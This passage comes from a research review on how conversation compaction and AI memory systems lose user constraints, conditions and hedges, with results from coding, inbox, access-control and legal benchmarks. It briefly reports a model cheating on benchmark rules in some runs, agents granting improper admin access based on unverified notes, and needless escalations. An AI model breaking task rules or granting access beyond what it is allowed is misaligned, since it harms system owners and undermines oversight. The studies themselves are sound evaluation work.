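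The constraint's position matters almost as much. For the same model and prompt, retention was 36% when the constraint was in the first user message, 57% when it was in the middle and 80% when it was in the last message before compaction. Retention was lower at the start than in the middle, unlike in Nelson Liu and colleagues' tests of looking up facts. Wang and colleagues suggest that retention depends on how far the constraint is from the summary request, which comes at the very end. Consistent with this, halving the length of the conversation raised retention by 23 percentage points for constraints at the start, 13 for those in the middle and 1 for those at the end.

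Repeating or stressing an instruction also helps it survive, up to a point. In the chats, most of the benefit of repetition came within the first 10 mentions, and little came after about 30. With the Anthropic prompt, putting "This is an important constraint" before the instruction raised gpt-oss-120b's retention in the tool-use setting from 9% to 22%. Saying that the constraint held for the rest of the session raised it to 18.5%, and doing both raised it to 24%. Preferences tended to survive best and process instructions worst, but even for preferences, average retention never exceeded 36% with the open-weight models.

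The developer can change the summary prompt instead. When the researchers added a sentence telling the model to preserve every lasting user constraint, retention in the chats rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3. Their own remedy, which stores constraints outside the summary, worked much better.

Artificial constraints may be unusually easy to lose because they are unrelated to the conversation around them, so the researchers also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software issues, together with the work that coding agents did on those issues. No method kept more than 28.6% of these constraints. Even so, the model that read the shortened text chose the compliant option 80 to 86% of the time, including after LLMLingua-2, which had kept under 1% of the constraints. Many real constraints probably require something a competent agent would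 do anyway. Losing one of those does little harm, unlike losing an instruction that goes against the obvious next step, as Yue's did.

### Rules that disappear while scores hold up

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on jobs that run for hours: replicating machine-learning papers, rebuilding software from scratch and training small language models. It varied when compaction started, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored about the same at every setting. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on replicating papers when compaction started at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when it started at 260,000 or later, but its scores on rebuilding software stayed about the same.

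The software task, ProgramBench, gives the agent a working program and its documentation, but not its source code. The first message forbids copying the original program, using the internet, and submitting work that derives from the original or merely wraps it. Salle and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 check every summary for these three rules. The summary prompt explicitly requested constraints that should persist, but on average 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth, 2.41 from the fifteenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth.

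An agent can lose all three rules and still score well, because its progress is on disk. After compaction it can reopen the code and see what it has built, but it can't learn from the code that the internet is off limits.

Agents rarely broke a rule even after a summary had dropped it. Salle and colleagues checked agents' behavior between one compaction and the next, excluding runs that had broken a rule before the first compaction. Agents broke 0.6% of the rules that the latest summary had dropped (23 of 3,940 cases) and 0.3% of those it had kept (3 of 1,040). The rate for dropped rules was twice as high, but with so few violations the difference could easily be chance. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated in 12 runs, and in 10 of them it did so before any compaction.

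The inbox experiment is better evidence that losing a constraint changes behavior, because it compared the same summaries with and without a reminder. The constraint also mattered at every step, because an agent sorting unwanted email always has the delete tool available. An agent writing code, by contrast, may forget the internet rule and never have a reason to go online.

### The arithmetic of repeated loss

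If each compaction removed the same share of the remaining rules, the first result would predict all the others. The first ProgramBench summary held 2.08 of the 3 rules, or about 69%. At that rate the tenth would hold

3 × 0.693¹⁰ ≈ 0.08 rules

The first summary held 2.08 rules and the tenth held 1.07. The average loss was therefore only about 7% of the remaining rules per compaction, since (1.07 / 2.08)^(1/9) ≈ 0.93.

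Averaging over different models can produce this pattern all by itself. Imagine that half the runs use a model that drops all three rules at once, and half use one that never drops any. The average is 1.5 rules after the first compaction and still 1.5 after the hundredth, though a constant 50% loss would leave practically nothing by the tenth. The real models were nearly that far apart:

| Model | Rules missing per summary, of 3 | Summaries missing all 3 |
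|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

Rules that make it through the first compaction may be less likely to be lost in later ones. Once a rule is in a short list of instructions, the next summary can copy the list.

The later losses also look worse because the mix of models changes as the runs go on. In the runs with the earliest compaction, Claude Opus 4.6 compacted about 5 times per run across the three benchmarks, GPT-5.4 about 15 times and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28. The later averages therefore come mostly from the models that drop the most rules, and the thirtieth summary's average, 2.65, is close to GPT-5.3-Codex's overall average. Some of the rise from 0.92 to 2.65 probably reflects which runs lasted that long, so the combined curve doesn't reliably show how fast any one model loses rules.

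Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, found the opposite pattern, with each later compaction losing more constraints than the first. They put 20 project constraints, such as a limit of 7 retries instead of the usual 3, into a simulated 88-turn conversation and compacted it three times. On average over five runs, 91% of the constraints survived the first compaction, 62% the second and 46% the third. If each compaction had kept 91% of the remaining constraints, 83% would have survived the second and 75% the third.

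The amount of compression is a likely explanation. The first compaction made the text 9 times shorter, presumably by removing a lot of padding. After the second, the text was 17 times shorter than the original, and after the third, 31 times. Each later compaction only about halved the text, but it was cutting a dense summary in which many of the sentences mattered. The number of compactions is therefore a poor predictor of loss without knowing how much each one cuts and how much padding is left.

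Zahn and Chana also had Claude condense 2,000 facts about drugs to about a 37th of their length, then asked it about specific facts. It answered 40% of the questions correctly, and for the other 60% it said that it didn't have the information rather than making up an answer. Claude could report that a fact was missing because it was asked about that fact. No such question prompts it to notice a missing constraint, and in the 88-turn test the model kept working with no sign of doubt and violated the constraints it had lost.

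### Reconciling 17% with 81%

Real users' instructions survived compaction much more often than the ones in Wang's tests. Salle and colleagues took 44 sessions, each with at least one compaction, from SWE-chat, a collection of recorded sessions between people and coding agents. Claude Sonnet 5 found 269 constraints that were still in force when a summary first replaced the history, and judged that 81% of them had survived. A second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, put the figure at 75.5%.

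The summaries dropped instructions about how to work and limits on what the agent could change about six times as often as requests for features. They lost 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of the limits, such as "don't touch X", but only 6.2% of the requests for features, such as a warning message that the program should display. The samples are small, with only 39 instructions about how to work. Salle and colleagues' explanation is that a model writing a summary mainly keeps what is needed to continue the task, and an agent can continue without the limits, though not correctly.

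Part of the gap between 17% and 81% comes from what each study counted. More than a third of the SWE-chat constraints were requests for features, which are part of the task and so wouldn't qualify as side constraints in Wang's tests. About 64% of SWE-chat's instructions about how to work and limits on what to change survived. The SWE-chat judge also accepted a constraint if the summary clearly implied it, while Wang's judge required the summary to state it.

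Differences between the models that wrote the summaries probably explain much of the remaining gap. The SWE-chat sessions came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while most of Wang's summaries came from small open-weight models. In Wang's results, GPT-5.4-mini with the Pi prompt kept 88% and 98% of constraints in two of the three settings, and Claude Opus 4.6 kept 83% of the ProgramBench rules. But GPT-5.3-Codex, also a strong model, kept only 9% of the same rules.

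Wang's standard test also places the constraint where it is most likely to disappear, at the start of a long conversation in which the user never mentions it again. The chats were particularly hard because the researchers made each one by joining about 128 separate conversations, so more than 250 user messages about other things followed the constraint. In a real coding session, the user may give an instruction shortly before compaction, or the agent may repeat it while working.

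The 17% figure is probably too pessimistic for someone using a leading commercial assistant, but 81% is too optimistic for an instruction like Yue's, because limits on what an agent may do are among the constraints that summaries lose most often.

### What a summary has room for

Tirmazi and colleagues ask how much even the best possible summary could preserve. They treat compaction as a problem in communication theory. Alice has the whole conversation and may send Bob one message of limited length. Bob then receives a question that Alice hasn't seen and has to answer it from her message alone. The shortest summary that keeps errors below a given rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that keeps Bob's errors below that rate. This follows because Alice's task is the same as writing the summary, and Bob's is the same as answering from it.

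Compaction is hard because the summary is fixed before anyone knows what will be asked. If any detail might matter later, the summary has to contain nearly everything to be safe for every question. A later compaction can't restore details that an earlier one dropped. How errors build up over many compactions is still an open problem in this theory.

The researchers tested Anthropic's compaction service with Claude Opus 4.8. They gave the model 15,000 web addresses and told it that it would later be asked only whether a given address was on the list. After compaction, the model answered wrongly 50.5 to 55.5% of the time, no better than guessing. With the full list still in view, its error rate was 2%. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for this kind of question, would have been wrong about a third of the time at the same size as the summary, and no method could have got below about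 26% in that space.

A 600-token summary has room for a seven-word side constraint such as "Don't act until I tell you to" and a dozen others, so lack of space is a poor explanation for losing one. Lack of space does explain why an assistant can't keep every qualification in a long conversation about medication or tax, where there may be hundreds and any one could turn out to matter.

It also separates two ways to shorten a history. A program can select some of the original messages and delete the rest, or a model can write new text. Writing can fit more information into the same space, and for some questions the theory proves that it does. But a message that survives selection whole still contains its "if" and its "until", whereas a rewritten one can turn "suggest deletions" into "delete". (Selection word by word, as in LLMLingua-2, doesn't offer that protection.)

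### Guesses that become findings

The constraints in all of these tests came from a user or a task prompt. No study of compaction appears to have tracked conditions in an assistant's own replies, like the one in the insurance example. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence, which is about hedges. The researchers collected 200 tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three, interrupted a successful run of each partway through, and had one of 12 recent models condense the history to a tenth of its length. The agent then continued from the summary. It completed 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the 12.

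The conditions here were much harsher than those in which Salle and colleagues found that compaction barely affects scores, so the two results may not conflict. The agent could take only as many further actions as the successful run had needed, so it had none to spare for rediscovering what the summary had left out. Many of the tasks were also web searches, in which the evidence exists only in the conversation. Success on those fell from 52.9% when compaction came a quarter of the way through to 34.6% when it came three quarters of the way through. On coding tasks, where the work is saved in files, success rose from 64.0% to 86.1% between the same two points. Some failures may have been unrelated to compaction, since an agent that has solved a task three times can still fail on the fourth try.

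The researchers then compared the summaries behind the failures with the original histories. The summary presented an unresolved hypothesis as established in 56.7% of the runs that ended early and 46.0% of the runs that used up all their actions. This is certainty inflation in the agent's record of its own work. Because the figures cover only failed runs, they can't show how often summaries do this in general or how many of the failures it caused. A causal link is plausible, though, because an agent whose summary lists its best guess as the answer has no reason to keep searching.

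## Conditional facts and hearsay in long-term memory

A compaction summary usually serves one task, but a note in long-term memory can still be in use months later. By the next storm, the homeowner may have forgotten the 30-day limit and be unable to correct a note that leaves it out.

### Three operations that can lose a condition

*MemFail* describes any memory system as three operations. Summarization turns a finished conversation into shorter text. Storage adds that text to the existing notes as a new note, merges it with an old one, replaces an old one with it, or leaves the notes unchanged. Retrieval searches the notes when a new question arrives and puts the closest matches into the model's prompt.

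In the insurance example, summarization might shorten the turn-3 sentence to "policy covers storm damage". Storage might keep the full sentence at first, then overwrite it when the homeowner remarks that "the insurer covers the house". Even if both operations work, retrieval may find the note about coverage but miss a separate note about the 30-day limit.

Retrieval usually works by similarity. A program converts each note into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same for the question and picks the notes whose numbers are closest. But a question can depend on a note without resembling it. *Keep It InMind* tested six memory systems and found that they could answer direct questions such as "What plants do I have at home?" but failed to apply the same facts when the connection required general knowledge. If a homeowner asks whether to collect three quotes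 before phoning the insurer, the system may not retrieve the note that contains a deadline, because the question doesn't mention one.

A model can also receive the right note and misapply it. *MemFail* counts this as a reasoning error by the model, not a failure of the memory system.

### Rules with an "only if"

*MemFail* tests conditions with rules of the form "E does B only if C", about invented people and pets. It has an easy version and a hard version, with 100 questions each. In the easy version, a short essay about a character states the whole rule in one sentence, such as "Sylas draws elaborate maps only if he has just finished a negotiation". After the memory system processes the essay, the user starts a new conversation, says that Sylas has just been meditating, and asks whether he would draw a map now. If the system kept only "Sylas draws elaborate maps", the assistant may wrongly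 answer yes.

The hard version spreads the rule over three non-adjacent sentences and bans words such as "if", "unless" and "only when". One essay mentions that Gideon paints tiny sailboats inside teacups, later that childhood keepsakes make him nostalgic, and later still that he usually does the painting in such moods. The user has just found Gideon's old toy soldier and asks whether he would paint now, and the expected answer is yes.

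The hard version therefore tests whether a system can infer a firm rule from an essay that only says "usually", as well as whether it retains a condition. *MemFail* attributes any gap between the versions to the rule being split, but the hard version also has softer wording and a different mix of correct answers, with 49 "yes" answers compared with 32 in the easy version.

The answer key also contains a logical mistake. In one example, Marek gives a carved coin only to people who have been his friends for at least seven years. A user who has known Marek for eight years asks whether he will give them one, and the model replies, "Probably — but not guaranteed." The key requires a plain yes, so the grader marks this as an error. But the model is right, because giving coins only to old friends doesn't mean giving one to every old friend. The key's mistake probably has little effect on the scores,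 since reasoning errors were rare.

### How the test assigns blame

A model judge, GPT-5-mini, examines all the stored notes, the notes that the system retrieved and the final answer. It asks four questions in order and stops at the first failure:

1. Do the stored notes contain the rule at all? If not, it is a storage error.
2. Does the stored version keep the critical details? If not, it is a summary error.
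3. Did the system retrieve it? If not, it is a retrieval error.
4. Did the model use it correctly? If not, it is a reasoning error.

In the hard version, a rule passes the first check only if the notes mention both the behavior and the condition in some form. In the easy version, the notes must preserve the condition itself. Because this check comes first, a condition that disappears completely during summarization oddly tends to count as a storage error, while one that only becomes vague, such as "after 5pm" turning into "in the evening", counts as a summary error. This fits the code repository for *MemFail*, which lists the easy version as a test of storage and retrieval and the hard version as a test of summarization.

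The published examples show that similar errors can get different labels. In three of them, a memory system weakened an "only" rule. Pixel watches birds only from the kitchen windowsill, but the system described Pixel as "often" drawn to that spot, which the paper calls a storage failure. A captain recites a proverb only when someone offers black tea, but the system left out both the "only" and the tea, which the paper calls a summary failure. A terrier barks only from the upstairs balcony, but the system said it "usually" barks there. The paper calls this a reasoning failure because the model predicted that the dog would run upstairs and bark.

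The judge agreed with human labels on 358 of 364 memories. This is good evidence that it followed its instructions, but not that following them reveals whether an error came from summary or storage. The division between the two is therefore best treated as approximate.

### The craftsman's threshold

In one *MemFail* rule, a craftsman named Thorne begins a new clockwork automaton only if his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. When the user reported that Thorne's motivation was about 5 and asked whether he would start one, the system retrieved a note that he builds tiny clockwork automatons and another that he keeps a motivation chart on the workshop wall, with stickers for weeks when his focus spikes.

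The notes preserve the behavior and the subject of the condition, but not the threshold. The model answered that he would probably not start a full build but might tinker, when the correct answer was no. Its guess leaned toward no because 5 out of 10 doesn't seem like a spike. At 7 out of 10 the correct answer would still be no, but the model could easily answer yes from the same notes.

Here, without the condition, the model gave an uncertain answer to a question that the original had settled. The same happened with a pet named Mochi, who naps on a catnip mouse after five uninterrupted minutes of chasing a laser pointer. After a six-minute chase, the model described the nap as "very likely" but not guaranteed. In both cases the notes still contained a hint that the behavior depended on something. "Policy covers storm damage" contains no such hint, so it gives a model less reason to hedge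 its answer.

### Stronger models and longer notes

*MemFail* compared four systems that write their notes in different ways. On the hard rules, all four mostly failed at summarization, by changing the original or cutting critical details. StructMem, which stores people and things in a network with labeled links, did well on conditional rules but badly at recalling several separate preferences. Mem0, which extracts individual facts and has a model decide which notes to add, update or delete, had the opposite pattern. A-MEM, which writes long descriptive notes, made fewer summary errors but used far more text than the others without a matching gain in accuracy. The fourth system, SimpleMem, filters and compresses conversations.

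In the human-checked sample, the systems should have supplied 364 memories. Of these, 150 arrived intact, 106 were stored but not retrieved, 56 were counted as never stored, and 52 had lost critical details. This is only a rough breakdown of where memories were lost, and it combines all five of the benchmark's tests, so it doesn't measure how often conditions were lost.

Using a stronger model to write and manage the memory systems' notes did not improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. *MemFail* suggests that more capable models write longer notes, which crowd the prompt, and concludes that these systems are limited by their design. The evidence for this is fairly narrow. The comparison covered GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Gemini 3.1 model. Most of these are small, and the largest models might behave differently. With 100 questions, a score near 50% also has a margin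 of error of about 10 points either way, so the comparison could have missed a modest benefit.

Retrieving more notes per question helped where retrieval was the problem, but did little for rules that had already lost details such as thresholds, because those details weren't in any note.

Longer notes improved accuracy on the hard conditional rules but sometimes reduced it on tasks that depended on retrieval. An embedding has to represent the whole note, so a long note about many subjects may not closely match a question about any one of them. Verbatim storage keeps the original text, so it can't lose a condition in summarization, but its entries are even longer, which can make the right one harder to retrieve.

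Short notes can also cause retrieval errors by separating a condition from what depends on it. One character in the benchmark, Eldon, does a private victory jig after a guildmaster gives him a thumbs-up. The search found the note about the thumbs-up but not the one about the jig, so the model predicted that he wouldn't dance.

The drawbacks of storing messages verbatim don't always outweigh the benefits. *SocialMemBench* (Owolabi, 2026) tested memory for group chats, where an assistant has to remember who said or wanted what. Searching the uncompressed messages scored 0.345 overall, close to the 0.369 that GPT-4o-mini scored with the whole conversation in view. Four memory frameworks, including Mem0, scored 0.12 to 0.18 overall and 0.25 to 0.46 on questions about attribution.

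### What memory products do to hearsay

*MemFail* tests whether memory systems keep the details of rules that are true of its characters. Memory systems can also store claims that were never certain. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested what happens to such claims in two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem, and in a comparison system that stored every message verbatim.

In the main test, a user mentions in passing that a colleague, Alice, has become an admin, someone with wide access to a computer system. Both products stored this every time as a standalone fact without recording who said it, which the verbatim system never did. For example, Mem0 stored "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026" from a remark that began with a broken coffee machine and ended with "anyway talk soon".

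The products lost attribution, along with the informal tone that might have made a reader want to check. Kwon presents this as hedged remarks turning into flat facts, and reports rates of 100% for the products and 0% for verbatim storage. But the listed remarks, such as "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday", are casual, not uncertain. The scoring looked for words that attribute the claim to someone, and it counted the label "user:", which the verbatim system puts in front of each message, so that system was bound to score zero.

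A smaller test in the same paper used real hedges to examine Zep, a product that stores facts as links in a network and keeps the original messages alongside them. Across 12 invented people, Zep never turned "probably an admin" into an unqualified fact. It did so with "rumor has it" in 11 of 12 cases, and it dropped the source from attributed claims in all 12.

Keeping the original message is useful only if retrieval returns it. In the embedding model that Kwon used, where identical texts score 1, the sentence with "probably" had a similarity of 0.91 to the unhedged claim. A paraphrase as confident as that claim scored 0.90. Similarity scores therefore provide little basis for ranking the hedged message above the unhedged one in a search for Alice's access level.

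*FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) also gave Mem0 ten rumors and hedged remarks. Mem0 stored notes from eight of them, and Kwon's automatic detector, described in a later section, flagged five as having lost a qualification. With only eight notes, the 95% interval for the share flagged is 31% to 86%, and the detector both misses some losses and flags some notes that lost nothing. In one case, Mem0 turned "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg" into a note that she "was promoted to admin around late July or early August 2026". The note left out that this was a rumor and added a date that nobody had mentioned.

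The same remark can also have different results in different runs. One remark produced no note in one run and the study's clearest example of lost hearsay in another.

### "Is", "probably" and "reportedly"

To test whether a lost hedge changes what an assistant does, Kwon skipped the memory products and put notes with different wording directly into the prompt of an agent that controls access to files and systems. Every note described Alice as an admin, but she was really a "viewer", the lowest of four levels. For each request, the agent could grant access, deny it or escalate the decision to someone else. The table shows how often it granted access that Alice should not have had.

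| Wording of the note | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's clearance "is" admin | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Probably" an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Reportedly" an admin | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 68% |
| Recorded as admin but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The rate could effectively reach only 81%, because the remaining requests were either allowed for viewers or forbidden even to admins. The models therefore accepted the unqualified note completely. Adding "probably" stopped both Claude models from granting anything improper and reduced the rate for the others. "Reportedly" made no difference for four of the five models.

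The weaker models' error rates varied with the degree of doubt expressed. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen made improper grants at an average rate of 13% across the words "probably", "may" and "might". The rate for "probably" alone was 40%, which is enough to bring the average for the three words to about 13%, so "may" and "might" must have produced almost no improper grants.

When the note began with "a user states", four models granted access about as often as before, and only Haiku's rate fell, to 47%. When it began with "a user thinks", the rate fell to zero for every model. Attributing a claim to someone may therefore offer little protection if the verb sounds certain.

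Other hearsay phrases had unpredictable effects. "I heard" completely stopped Sonnet from granting access, but Llama granted it as if the claim were a plain fact. "Sources say" worked on none of the three models tested. Newer models may do better. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 improperly granted access in only 5% of cases on average across "reportedly", "someone said" and "rumor has it", but GPT-5.4-mini still averaged 41%.

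The models' written explanations suggest two reasons why they accepted claims hedged with "reportedly". GPT-4o-mini and Llama didn't discuss the hedge in any of the 19 grants that Kwon examined for each, and sometimes rewrote "reportedly an admin" as "an admin". Sonnet discussed it in 18 of 19, noted that nobody had verified the claim, and granted access anyway. Kwon identified these discussions by searching for keywords, and the explanations may not match what caused the decisions. If they do, GPT-4o-mini and Llama lost the hedge while reasoning, whereas Sonnet noticed it and considered the evidence good enough.

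A general bias toward approving requests doesn't explain the pattern, because all three models tested wrongly denied every request when Alice was an admin but the note described her as a viewer. Changing the note to "probably only a viewer" stopped Sonnet and Llama from doing so, but not GPT-4o-mini.

"Probably" was less effective in a second task, in which an agent approved expenses and its note overstated the remaining budget. Sonnet wrongly approved 38% of requests when the note stated the figure flatly, and 33% when the note put it at "probably around" that amount. This may be partly because an agent can calculate with an estimate. A $500 request looks safe against a budget of "probably around $5,000", but "probably an admin" provides no comparable margin.

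Small changes in how a note expressed doubt also had large effects. In this budget task, GPT-4o-mini made no wrong approvals when the note described the figure as recorded but never reconciled. In another of Kwon's budget tests, where the note gave a figure and added in parentheses that nobody had reconciled it, the model made wrong decisions 66% of the time, the same as with no warning. Kwon's explanation is that models ignore a warning attached to a confident claim but respond when the claim itself is tentative. That is plausible, but such different results from such similar wordings are also a reason to be cautious about generalizing from any single phrase.

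Hedges can also make models escalate requests unnecessarily when the memory is correct. When the note was accurate and had no hedge, every model decided every request correctly. Labeling the information as unverified made Haiku escalate 74% of these requests and Sonnet 42%, but had no effect on Qwen. An instruction not to trust the memory made all five models escalate every request.

Giving the agent a second source worked better than any warning about the note. With a reliable staff directory to consult, the three models tested made no improper grants or needless escalations, even when the note was wrong. For the homeowner, the equivalent is access to the policy document. When the agent has only the note, Kwon recommends recording the claim in tentative words from the start. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) examines a related change to how a system records what someone told it.

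Storing remarks verbatim didn't solve the problem on its own either. When the models received the original casual remark about Alice's promotion, Sonnet escalated the requests it should not grant, but the other four granted as many of them as they did with the rewritten fact.

### An honest remark that went out of date

A stored fact can mislead even when nobody was wrong or careless. Kwon wrote four longer conversations in which someone truthfully mentions that Alice has become an admin, and then the discussion moves on. Later, Alice becomes a viewer again. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then handled four requests per conversation, using the notes that Mem0 or LangMem had made.

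If someone mentioned the change in the same conversation, Mem0 and LangMem both updated their notes, and the agent granted no improper access in 16 requests. If the change happened elsewhere, both products kept the promotion as a current fact. The agent then granted improper access in 11 of 16 requests with Mem0's notes and 12 of 16 with LangMem's.

The published examples only partly support Kwon's claim that the stored fact carries no trace of its age. Mem0's note dated the promotion to around June 19, 2026, and added that Alice was "now" handling software releases. LangMem's note placed the promotion "last week", which becomes false after a few weeks. A precise date is better than "last week", but an agent can't tell from it how long the fact will remain true.

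It isn't clear how much the rewriting contributed, because Kwon didn't repeat this test with verbatim notes or with notes that limited the claim to the date of the conversation. An agent that read the original remark but not the later change might well have made the same decisions. Similarly, in the homeowner's case, a note that preserved every qualification from turn 3 would still be wrong if the insurer shortened the reporting period to 14 days when the policy was renewed.

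### Where lost hedges do the most harm

These tests use conversations written to contain the problem, so they can't show how common it is. Kwon looked for it in more ordinary material by having a model extract 1,415 notes from emails at the energy company Enron. Kwon then labeled 101 of the notes by whether they would mislead a later reader. Of the 94 with usable labels, 29 were misleading.

Only 2 of those 29 notes (7%) were misleading because they had lost a hedge, an attribution, a negation or a scope restriction. The other 27 contained claims that the model had invented or wrongly inferred. One note read "Lynn works with Steve in logistics", but the email's sender had only asked Lynn and Steve whether logistics could build a report. Among 20 misleading notes from conversations full of hearsay, 11 (55%) had lost a qualification.

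These percentages are shares of misleading notes, not of all notes, so they don't mean that 55% of notes about hearsay lose a hedge or that notes from email rarely lose one. The detector flagged 406 of the 1,415 email notes, but Kwon judged only about a third of the flagged notes in the labeled sample to be misleading. Dropping "according to Lynn" usually does no harm when nobody disputes that a meeting is on Thursday. Dropping the source does more harm when a claim rests only on something someone overheard.

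The difference between the two settings is unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain. Kwon wrote the hearsay conversations for this purpose and labeled the notes from them earlier, using a different procedure. Kwon describes the 55% as an upper bound for that setting. Kwon was also the only person to label the emails, and in a second, blind pass over 40 notes, 28 of the new labels matched the old ones. Kwon, an independent researcher, wrote both papers alone and built the tool tested in the second, so someone else still needs to replicate the findings on hearsay.

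Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, provide some independent evidence from two collections of naturally occurring notes. They took notes that seemed unsupported by the passages the memory system had cited and searched the rest of the earlier conversation for support. They found it for nearly 60% of these notes, while 17 to 21% remained unsupported. Similarly, a note without the 30-day condition could look wrong beside turn 3 but be justified by a date the homeowner gave at turn 9.

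The faults that Liu and Zhao looked for included notes that changed the status of an event, for example by recording a plan as something that had happened. They found that distorted and missing memories could both make later answers worse. Discarding every doubtful note to protect users would therefore cause its own harm. In the homeowner's case, it would remove the false assurance about coverage, but also any record that there was a deadline to check.

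## Consequences for medical, legal and consumer advice

At turn 20, the homeowner asks for advice, which is harder to get right than general information. "The policy covers storm damage reported within 30 days" is correct for any reader, but "the policy covers your roof" is correct only if the homeowner reported the damage in time, which the assistant can't know unless the homeowner has told it.

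People who want advice rarely give all the relevant facts. They may mention a date or an allergy once, early on, or leave it out because they don't know it matters. A homeowner who has never heard of the 30-day limit has no reason to mention the date of the report. The homeowner would learn to check the date from the condition in the assistant's answer, so losing a condition does the most harm to people who left out the fact it depends on.

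An assistant that lacks a fact can silently make one up, state an assumption, decline to answer, give a conditional answer or ask. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) uses these categories to score models on 274 math, logic and everyday word problems with missing or conflicting premises. Models had particular trouble with problems in which the researchers had cut down a condition or disrupted a qualifier, and GPT-5 got its lowest scores on those two types.

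### Exceptions in legal text

Legal documents often state a rule first and take part of it back later. Suppose a lease contains this clause: "The tenant may end this lease on 60 days' notice, except during the first year. This exception does not apply to a tenant whose employer moves them more than 50 miles away." A summary might leave out both exceptions or only the second:

| Tenant | Full clause | Summary without either exception | Summary without the employer exception |
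|---|---|---|---|
| In month 8, no job move | Can't leave | Can leave | Can't leave |
| In month 8, employer moves them 80 miles | Can leave | Can leave | Can't leave |
| In month 20 | Can leave | Can leave | Can leave |

The shortest summary misleads the first tenant, who may sign a new lease and pay two rents. The longer one misleads the second tenant, who may turn down a transfer or pay rent on an empty apartment. Neither misleads the third, so testing the summaries only on tenants in their second year would reveal no problem.

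No published test appears to measure how often models leave exceptions out of summaries of contracts or statutes, but some papers describe the error. *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents* (2025) warns that a model's answer about a privacy policy may omit exceptions to the rules on keeping data, or the conditions under which a company may share it. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), which is about whether simplified legal sentences keep their meaning, gives the example of a clause whose maximum coverage amount is missing from the simplified version. Most of its annotators were reluctant to call any two sentences equivalent, partly because of the legal risk of doing so, and the researchers toned down the top of their rating scale.

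For court judgments, the closest measurement is *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test built from Korean court decisions. It gives a model a legal text and a ready-made statement, such as a candidate summary, and the model has to label the statement true or false. Some of the false statements contain invented facts or citations. In others, everything stated is correct, but the researchers removed something that the legal result depends on.

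The 13 models were much worse at rejecting incomplete statements than invented ones. OpenAI's gpt-5.4 had the best overall score, with 0.933 on inventions and 0.533 on omissions. The average for omissions across all models was 0.450. These scores are macro-F1, which averages performance on the true and the false statements. Flipping a coin would score about 0.5 if the two were equally common.

In one case, the Korean Supreme Court held that a mortgage contract was void because a party lacked the capacity to make decisions. Qwen3.5-9B accepted a summary that stated this conclusion correctly but left out the evidence for the finding, the court's reasons for rejecting the lower court's view, and a note that the plaintiff's filing was still procedurally valid. A lawyer who reads only that summary can't tell whether the ruling applies to someone with a milder impairment.

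The models only judged text that the researchers had prepared, so these scores don't measure how often models write incomplete summaries. The scores also cover three tasks besides summarization, and the worst results came from picking out relevant precedents. The wording of the question may partly explain the poor results, since a model that takes "true or false" literally could call an incomplete summary true if every sentence in it is true. Still, the results suggest that one model can't be relied on to check another's legal summaries, at least with a plain true-or-false question.

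### Questions whose answers depend on a condition

Question-answering benchmarks usually have one correct answer per question, which makes them a poor model of advice. *ConditionalQA* (Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, 2021) introduced a benchmark in which an answer may hold only under stated conditions. It uses 652 pages of British government guidance on subjects such as visas and benefits. Paid workers saw only a page's table of contents and opening section, then described a personal situation and asked a question about it. As with real requests for advice, their descriptions included irrelevant details and left out important ones.

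In one example, Ann's husband has died, and she wants to know whether she can get help with the funeral costs. She meets one requirement because she was his partner. The answer is "yes" if she is arranging a funeral in the UK, but may be "no" if another close relative of his is in work. She doesn't say where the funeral will be or whether his close relatives work, so a complete response gives both answers, each with its condition.

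For some questions with conditional answers, the researchers also had workers add one of the missing facts to the person's story. Annotators then answered the new version. The added fact settles a condition, as "day 10" does in the insurance example, and tests whether a model accounts for this.

For each answer, the stricter of the two scores is

score = (1 if the answer matches exactly, otherwise 0) × F1 of the conditions

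where F1 combines the share of listed conditions that belong with the share of required conditions that the model listed. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" with one condition. A bare "yes" scores 0, "yes" with the right condition scores 1, and "yes" with the right condition and an unnecessary one scores 2/3. If no condition is missing, the model has to list none.

In 2021, the best model Sun and colleagues tested got 64.9% of yes/no answers right, barely more than the 62.2% it would have got by always answering "yes". Its score was 49.1% when the conditions attached to each answer also counted. The researchers got their best results on this stricter score when the model listed no conditions.

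Later models improved, but mainly on the answers. Lin, Lai and Feng (2024), in *Chain of Condition*, split the task into steps. The model first finds every condition in the text and works out whether the rule requires all of them or any one of them. It then checks each condition against the person's story. A short computer program does the logic and lists the conditions that are still open, and the model writes the answer. The table gives exact-match scores when the model received only the relevant sections of each page:

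| Model and method | Answer alone | Answer with conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, simple prompt | 59.5 | 23.9 |
| GPT-3.5, in steps | 64.6 | 52.9 |
| GPT-4, in steps | 70.8 | 56.9 |
| GPT-3.5, in steps, only questions with a condition still open | 56.0 | 18.9 |

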